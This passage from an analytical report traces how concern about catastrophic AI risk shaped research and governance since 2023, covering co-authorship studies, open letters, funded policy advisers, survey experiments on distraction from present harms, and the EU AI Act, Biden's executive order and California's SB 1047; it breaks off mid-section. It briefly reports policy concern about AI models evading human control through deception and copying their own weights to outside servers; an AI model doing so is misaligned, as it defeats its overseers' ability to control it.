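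The study's other headline finding is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of all connections between safety and ethics. In the detailed results, the figure is 88.1%, but it applies to the 5% of authors with the most co-authors, not to papers. It is the share of the shortest co-author chains between the two communities that run through those authors. For example, if a safety researcher has written with Ben, and Ben has written with an ethics researcher, the chain between them runs through Ben.

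Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and recalculated. The top 5% of authors were then on 86.4% of the chains, almost as many as before. Prolific authors are in the middle of most chains in any co-author network, so this concentration is weak evidence of a division between safety and ethics. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is better evidence of the division.

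The same goes for how fragile the connections are. When the team removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 1% fell from 58% to zero, but it also fell to zero when the team shuffled the labels.

These results suggest that co-authorship is unlikely to be the main way the idea of catastrophic risk reached people who work on AI ethics. But the idea could also have spread when scholars cited each other's papers, responded to each other's arguments or sat on panels together, none of which a study of co-authorship would detect. The study also covers technical conferences rather than policy journals, where readers would be more likely to find the articles by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and by Stix and Maas.

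The safety community also has its own unusual channels. Ahmed and colleagues describe four: web forums combined with career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* likewise says that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A graduate who reads the forums, gets career advice and joins a minister's staff could carry the idea into a government strategy without publishing anything. This would explain how a community can have "outsized policy sway", as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) puts it when summarising Ahmed and colleagues, while being isolated in the co-author network.

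Roytburg and Miller think the division carries over into policy, with each community giving policymakers an incomplete view of the problem. As an example, they say the first *International AI Safety Report* largely neglects bias and fairness. That claim is too strong, since the report's 13 risks included bias and privacy.

### ChatGPT, the letters and the scientists

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, linked the government's actions in 2023 to the release of ChatGPT. In her foreword to the plan for the AI Safety Institute, she called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and wrote that the technology's rapid progress had been a surprise. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also reported that Britain created its Frontier AI Taskforce following the attention that ChatGPT had attracted. Donelan's explanation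 may not cover every reason the government acted, but it is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than timing alone.

The research counts also fit this explanation. Roytburg and Miller counted 938 safety and ethics papers combined in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 (up 26%) and 1,871 in 2024 (up 58%). A delay of about a year makes sense if researchers chose new subjects after seeing ChatGPT and then had to do the work and get through peer review. However, the increase covers ethics as well as safety, so it reflects interest in AI's problems generally and not only in catastrophe.

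Experts had tried open letters before. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists published a warning in April 2014, and many AI experts later signed a Future of Life Institute letter on making AI robust and beneficial. The White House responded in 2016 by advising that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Support from well-known scientists was evidently not enough to change policy while the technology seemed remote.

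The first of the 2023 letters called for an immediate six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", as Bareis and colleagues quote it. The second asked world leaders to make preventing extinction a priority. Its signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Bengio had thought in the mid-2010s that there were more pressing problems, and his change of mind was harder to dismiss than a warning from a philosopher or a physicist.

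The clearest documented effect is that von der Leyen quoted the second letter in her September 2023 speech. Bengio also took on official roles, chairing the international report on AI safety and, from 2024, a working group on the EU's code of practice, as Bareis and colleagues note.

But the second letter can't explain everything that happened that spring. On 24 May, six days before its publication, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reports that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". The letters were also partly a response to the new models, since the first asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. They are best understood as one of the ways ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected politics, rather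 than as a wholly separate cause.

### Advisers in Washington, London and Brussels

**Washington** has the best-documented network. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence", although Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

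Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy officer, sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would promote licences for advanced AI that only a few large companies could obtain.

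The people and organisations named gave these replies:

- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.
- Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided" and said many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe.
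- Moskovitz promised to return any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.
- RAND and CSET both said that donors did not control their findings.

An Open Philanthropy page complicates Zwetsloot's answer. In August 2022 it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

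The closest thing to a traceable effect on legislators involves Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several outside policy specialists and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He later testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico also noted that RAND's $5.5 million grant arrived in the same month as the email. Any link between the two is inferred from timing, and RAND's spokesman said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

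Documents released later show a similar pattern in the Biden White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the administration in 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper cautioned that donors often back people who already agree with them. The best-known policy linked to Buchanan restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which officials could support because of military competition even if they had no concern about loss of control.

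The wording of American documents also suggests that the network's influence was limited. Few of the federal documents in the AGORA archive mention AI pursuing its own goals, and more of them probably would if the network had controlled Washington's agenda.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends philanthropy as the main source of money for an organisation that would monitor loss of control, because this funding would be independent of AI companies. It also warns that AI safety donors are "not ideologically neutral" and could shape what the organisation monitors and how it presents its findings.

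**London** relied more on entrepreneurs and company leaders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the new taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding (UK Government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, became vice-chair of its advisory board and was one of the prime minister's representatives in preparing the Bletchley summit. Time reported that he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and saw himself as a bridge between them and the government.

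Officials defended recruiting from this small community by citing a lack of expertise in government. A UK Government report on the taskforce supported its case for hiring specialists by quoting former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said that nobody in government could get AI right. Supporters and critics of the fellowships in Washington also agreed that a shortage of technical staff had created the opening for them.

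Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The appointments show who had access, but dominance is harder to establish. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety and called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. The committee wanted stronger rules on governance and transparency at the AI Safety Institute to guard against *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even so, it asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models and said smaller catastrophes, with more than 1,000 British deaths, could not be ruled out.

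Experts' access to ministers also didn't keep policy focused on AI safety. Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, at a meeting where, according to the New Statesman, ministers agreed on their commitment to AI. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes Britain moving away from AI safety and towards the new American priorities within months. The governments in London and Washington had changed, though the experts and institutes were still in place.

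The evidence about Brussels concerns public roles more than private money. Von der Leyen's quotation and Bengio's appointment, both publicly documented, show that prominent scientists had influence there, but not that a donor or company arranged either one.

### Did companies promote the fear because it helped them?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives have exaggerated the future dangers of their own products. He considers this tactic new, since tobacco companies fought regulation by saying the evidence of harm was too weak. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the EU's AI Act, all of which threatened profits. Talk of extinction made those issues look small and gave the impression that only the companies could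 control what they had built.

AI companies' role in the shift is partly documented. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and discussed existential threats with Sunak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI. Critics saw licensing as a way to keep competitors out.

Kayser-Bril infers the executives' motive from their conduct and offers no internal document or witness. He points out that no executive who called for the pause in March 2023 observed it, and that Musk had once promoted a futuristic transport scheme to block a high-speed railway. He says executives more likely saw the power of the story and used it than met in secret to agree on it.

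His account of the history also has problems. A 2016 White House report described a scenario in which humanity goes extinct, though he says American documents from that year never included societal collapse in their lists of AI risks. Britain's government had acknowledged the risk from misaligned AGI in 2021, before the companies had a popular chatbot to defend. The Center for AI Safety organised the May 2023 statement, which had hundreds of signatories, but he describes it as published by two of them, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the speech he treats as a success for the industry, von der Leyen urged Parliament to finish the AI Act.

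In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) respond to the related argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and lets executives dominate public debate. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate but point out that many other people take part, and they question whether talk of existential risk made the executives prominent. Prunkl, who had co-written one of the bridging papers, is also a co-author of this one.

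Their reply shows that another cause fits the sequence of events equally well, but it doesn't rule out that companies benefited. A company could take advantage of a fear it had not created, and an executive could sincerely believe in a danger and also like the rules proposed to address it.

Companies' later behavior fits a limited version of the industry-interest argument, in which they welcomed talk of catastrophe while it led to meetings and voluntary promises, and opposed it once it led to binding rules. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. By April 2026, political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were attacking the safety community as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).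 This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that promoting fear of catastrophe has been a lasting corporate strategy. The companies also disagreed with one another from the start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, made nearly the opposite accusation. He claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had bought a global campaign of fear that was harming the American industry. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025). The foundation replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing risks and realising AI's benefits. A single poll can't show what caused the gap, because Chinese and American respondents differ in many ways besides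 their exposure to one foundation's grants.

Donors now pay for public persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content since launching a media programme in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. This funding may affect opinion in 2026, but it came too late to explain what governments wrote in 2023.

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch itself had taken a less conspiratorial line than Kayser-Bril. It said that it took long-term risks seriously, but that longtermism and effective altruism received "outsized resources" because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. On this view, wealthy people fund ideas they like, and the funding puts more staff, papers and advisers behind those ideas, without anyone needing to have planned it.

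### Evidence from newer models

By 2026, officials could cite behaviour that testers had observed, and the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* opens by doing so. The Bletchley Declaration contains no comparable reference. One would expect this difference if new evidence was changing what governments wrote.

This evidence can't have caused the 2023 shift, and it didn't lead steadily to stronger official language afterwards. Models kept improving after Bletchley, yet the Paris and New Delhi summit texts left out loss of control, while China's safety framework gave it more prominence. Governments with access to much the same public research therefore made different choices about what to put in writing.

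## Has attention to catastrophe displaced attention to present harms?

Attention to catastrophe probably hasn't displaced the public's attention to present harms. In three survey experiments from 2024, people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but stayed about as worried about present harms. Research on AI ethics has also kept growing, although research on AI safety has overtaken it. The evidence on lawmakers is mixed, and it is much thinner because no available study measures how legislatures have divided their time.

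### The displacement claim and two replies

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) makes the fullest ethical case for this claim. It argues that extinction grabs headlines, so people give it too much weight and pay less attention to harms that are already happening. These include algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, the replacement of human creative work, misinformation and loss of privacy. As an example of bias, it cites a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender.

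They also see a deliberate element. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They say the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends this view, concedes that it favours moving resources from present problems such as global poverty to preventing extinction. If donors and officials acted on it, displacement would be intended, not a side effect of news coverage.

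Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), the Internet Governance Project's summary of an earlier version, lists three errors he sees behind the fear of extinction. People imagine that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, attribute human desires and self-preservation to it, and overrate the power of superior calculation.

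If Mueller is right, any time spent on AGI is wasted, even if it takes no attention away from present harms. Jecker and colleagues object only to how attention is divided. They want existential risk taken seriously alongside other concerns, and they complain that discussions of AI and extinction usually leave out nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024), a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He asks why people shouldn't care about both present and catastrophic risks, since good regulation has to deal with both. He accepts that time and money are limited, and his rule for dividing them is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore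 it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

Price's rule concerns how people ought to divide their attention. It doesn't show that present harms have lost no attention, and someone who accepted the rule could defend moving some attention away from those harms.

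*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda and colleagues, assesses the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It identifies two premises: that such talk has certain effects, such as more investment in AI and laws aimed at future systems, and that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that more investment, for instance, could pay for work on both existential risk and present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

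Whether displacement has happened is an empirical question. Attention to extinction might reduce attention to bias, but it might instead draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more alert to every kind of AI harm. The answer could also differ between the public, researchers and their funders, and lawmakers.

### What happened when people read about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, each of whom took part only once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

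Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If headlines about catastrophe distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the change compared with the control group. Brackets contain p-values adjusted for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

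| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

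The headlines changed opinions about existential risk, so participants evidently paid attention to them. Most of the estimated effects on opinions about immediate harms are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

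The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. One might expect displacement there, because a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The third study did not replicate the result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. But all its participants were American, whereas half of those in the second study were British, so an effect specific to Britain remains possible.

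The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The narrower reading fits the design better. The treatment was only five headlines, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction warnings. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of a little more coverage, not of all the coverage since 2023. Participants could also rate every risk highly, so they did not have to choose between risks.

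A later survey did force respondents to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

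Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest score of the six themes and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so their wording could affect the ranking. For example, a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

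Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction and want the public to demand tougher rules, so they had no obvious reason to want the theme to fail. Their survey still suggests that the theme of extinction moves the American public much less than jobs and children do. It doesn't test displacement, because it didn't compare people who had heard about extinction with people who hadn't. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the open letters of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

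All these surveys took place before the autumn of 2026, when governments again raised the risk of losing control of AI in joint statements. Public opinion may have changed since then.

### Research and its funding

Whether safety research has displaced ethics research depends on whether ethics is compared with safety or with all conference papers. In Silva's count of papers at ten conferences, ethics made up about 90% of the combined safety and ethics papers in 2020 and 49% in 2025. But the number of ethics papers kept pace with the growth of the conferences.

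The three specialist ethics conferences published 40% of ethics papers in 2020 to 2022 and 32% in 2023 to 2025, so ethics researchers did not retreat to their own conferences either. Safety has still become the larger subject at the main machine learning and language conferences, with 1,255 papers in 2025 compared with 836 on ethics.

Silva's strongest evidence of neglect comes from the topics safety researchers study. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva argues that the field's definition of catastrophe leaves out harms that Black people already suffer. The split between safety and ethics papers is partly a result of how Silva defined the two fields for the language model, which led it to assign most work on social bias to ethics.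 Two other results don't depend on those definitions. More than half of the 254 papers that focus on race appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only three of the 254 use safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

These figures don't show that fear of catastrophe crowded out ethics, because so few of the safety papers are about catastrophe. If safety research did draw people away from ethics, most of them went to work on interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training, which also have commercial uses. A count of papers also can't show how many ethics papers researchers would have written if safety had not become fashionable.

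AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely address each other's concerns. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers and used a language model to judge how far each engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers, under 1%, were mainly attacks on the other field. Safety papers are therefore unlikely to have persuaded many researchers to leave ethics. Competition for money, jobs and students could still draw researchers away, and a study of published texts would not detect it.

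Companies' research priorities fit the displacement claim better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left ethics and bias mostly to academics.

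Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to risks after release, such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found such terms in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation, after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors.

They blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, but they didn't test either explanation. Commercial incentives could account for most of the pattern. A company that studies how its chatbot misleads patients may create evidence for a lawsuit, while alignment research also makes the chatbot more useful to customers. But the universities' figure is also low, at 6%, and they don't sell the products. The search also relied on keywords, so it would miss a paper on deepfakes whose abstract never used a word such as "misinformation".

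Some funders increased their support for work on present harms after the extinction warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. These examples make it unlikely that funding for such work collapsed, at least in 2023, but they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction.

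### Why lawmakers could be different

The survey experiments can't show how lawmakers spend their time. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely determine policy. Respondents gave AI low priority in their own 2025 surveys in five countries. A few ministers, legislators and advisers could therefore have changed the agenda without a change in public opinion.

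Lawmakers also have to divide limited time between issues, which survey participants don't. A participant can quickly rate both bias and extinction as very serious, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't use that time for bias.

In late 2023, people close to the AI safety community argued that lawmakers were still addressing present harms. The best evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a critic of the focus on extinction, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

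This evidence covers only a few months, and introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provisions on both kinds of harm.

The Bletchley summit is a better example of displacement. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes get enough time and staff, but a summit agenda can't show whether they do.

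Later evidence is also mixed. Few of the recent state laws on AI appear to address frontier models, so state legislatures have not focused only on catastrophic risk. The federal documents in the AGORA archive mention discrimination less often than dangerous capabilities but more often than AI pursuing its own goals. Those totals combine several years, so they can't show whether attention to one concern rose as attention to another fell.

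Institutions that specialise in advanced AI have narrowed their scope more clearly. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped focusing on bias in 2025, and the second *International AI Safety Report* dropped its separate section on bias. Companies' frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, which Silva also discusses, mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination that would require the company to act, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

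Silva concludes that AI safety has shifted political focus away from present harms, in the United States and abroad. The narrower institutions are consistent with that, but Silva's counts measure research, not politics. Other causes are also plausible. Silva notes that research and policy associated with diversity and inclusion are under attack, which would discourage officials from working on bias even if nobody feared extinction. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* blames hype about AGI for distracting policymakers from better-defined goals, but that hype can come from people who promise great benefits as well as from people who warn of disaster.

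### What data would settle the question?

Researchers could measure much of this directly from the agendas and hearing records that legislatures publish. They would code each hearing by subject and count the hours spent on each subject before and after the spring of 2023. The count would have to include subjects other than AI. The following example shows why, using a hypothetical committee that sits for 40 days a year.

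| | Present AI harms | Catastrophic AI risk | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 6 days | 0 days | 34 days |
| Afterwards, version A | 8 days | 6 days | 26 days |
| Afterwards, version B | 3 days | 6 days | 31 days |

Catastrophic risk takes six days in both versions. In version A, present harms fall from 100% to 57% of the time spent on AI but get two more days than before, because all the added time comes from subjects outside AI. In version B, the time spent on present harms falls by half, as the displacement claim predicts.

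If a committee spent less time on present harms after hearing warnings about extinction, that would not prove the warnings were the cause. The committee might have finished a privacy bill and no longer needed hearings on it. Researchers could compare it with committees that heard little about extinction, and check whether time for present harms fell only where the warnings had been prominent. They could also look for cancelled hearings, bills that lost their staff, and agency investigators reassigned from discrimination cases to frontier models. Interviews with the officials who made those decisions could help establish their reasons.

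## Did the shift change what governance documents recommend?

The shift changed a few of the measures that governance documents recommend. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials have tied rules to the amount of computing power used to train a model, required reports on unreleased models, and named loss of control among the dangers developers should test for. Such measures are hard to find in earlier official documents, and present harms alone would not explain them. Many other recommendations repeat older calls for testing, transparency and oversight. The most far-reaching ideas, such as limits on how fast AI may improve, appear only in American proposals that have not become law.

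No available study has tested whether scholarly papers that merely mention the risk recommend anything different from papers that don't.

### A test for changed recommendations

A recommendation counts as changed here if it meets three conditions:

1. It is new to mainstream governance documents. An idea that only specialists in catastrophic risk had proposed before still counts as new.
2. The text itself ties the recommendation to a catastrophic risk, such as loss of control or AI that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction.
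3. Present harms alone would not explain the recommendation in the form it takes.

The third condition is the hardest to judge, as rules about switching off AI systems show. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that helps run a water supply, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A later rule of the same kind would fail the condition because a stop button is useful against ordinary faults. A duty to be able to halt a model that is still in training could meet it, because that model has no users to harm yet.

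The test is stricter than the grade "one aim among several", which a document can receive for an old recommendation if that recommendation addresses the risk. Passing the test doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe caused a measure, since lawmakers might want the measure for military or commercial reasons and cite catastrophe because doing so persuades people.

### The EU AI Act, before and after

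The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. It required providers of high-risk systems to test them, keep records, allow for human oversight, complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market, and report serious incidents. These five measures now sound like responses to advanced AI, but they were already in a proposal about present harms. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

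The release of ChatGPT would probably have led the EU to include those models in the law even if no one had warned of catastrophe. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on all providers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many tasks. It cited risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

The final EU AI Act, of June 2024, sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

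One of the law's recitals lists possible systemic risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes the phrase "unintended issues of control", which it attributes to international approaches. Diplomats had agreed on that wording in the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and it was in EU law by the following summer.

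But the same recital also names discrimination and disinformation, so the duty to assess systemic risk responds to both kinds of concern. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter group partly because of its reach, and one benchmark for reach is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach would make sense as a criterion in a law concerned only with bias, but the computing threshold is harder to explain that way, since a small hiring program can discriminate as badly as a large one.

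The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a model in the stricter group must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bias is not among the four, although signatories must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

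Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using such a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to report incidents by set deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach can include a model copying its own weights to an outside server, which is a catastrophic-risk concern that goes beyond harms such as biased hiring software.

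Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe the AI Act as focusing on present harms rather than speculative future ones. This description fits the 2021 proposal much better than the adopted text. They also argue that fixed categories assume officials can identify risks in advance, even though a "low-risk" system might do serious damage in a setting nobody foresaw. This criticism applies to both versions. They would prefer continuous monitoring and categories that change with experience.

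### Washington: a reporting duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This non-binding document called for testing before deployment, continued monitoring and independent evaluation to protect people from unsafe or discriminatory systems. It is the baseline for judging any later American call for "testing and transparency".

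Unlike the Blueprint, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training certain powerful models, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. It defined the models by the serious dangers they might pose, such as making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

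Until officials set detailed criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold makes sense only if the drafters were worried about biological weapons. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

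The reporting duty meets all three conditions. It began during training, before a model could cause harms such as wrongly refusing someone a loan, and the order listed evasion of human control as a reason for it. Most of the order's provisions on fraud, discrimination and jobs had earlier counterparts.

Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the threshold equates computing power with danger and reduces governance to containing technology, neglecting labour and economic harms. This criticism of the threshold has some force, because a model's danger also depends on its design and use, but it is unfair to the order as a whole, which dealt with workers and civil rights in other parts.

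President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it, so compulsory reporting ended. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept some related recommendations. It called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for research on AI control.

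Pre-release checks then returned by other means. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Because this practice is unwritten, it doesn't meet the second condition, which requires a text that gives reasons.

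### California: a veto, then a lighter law

California's SB 1047 was the first major attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models because of catastrophic risk. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely before training it. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or from a model acting with little human oversight.

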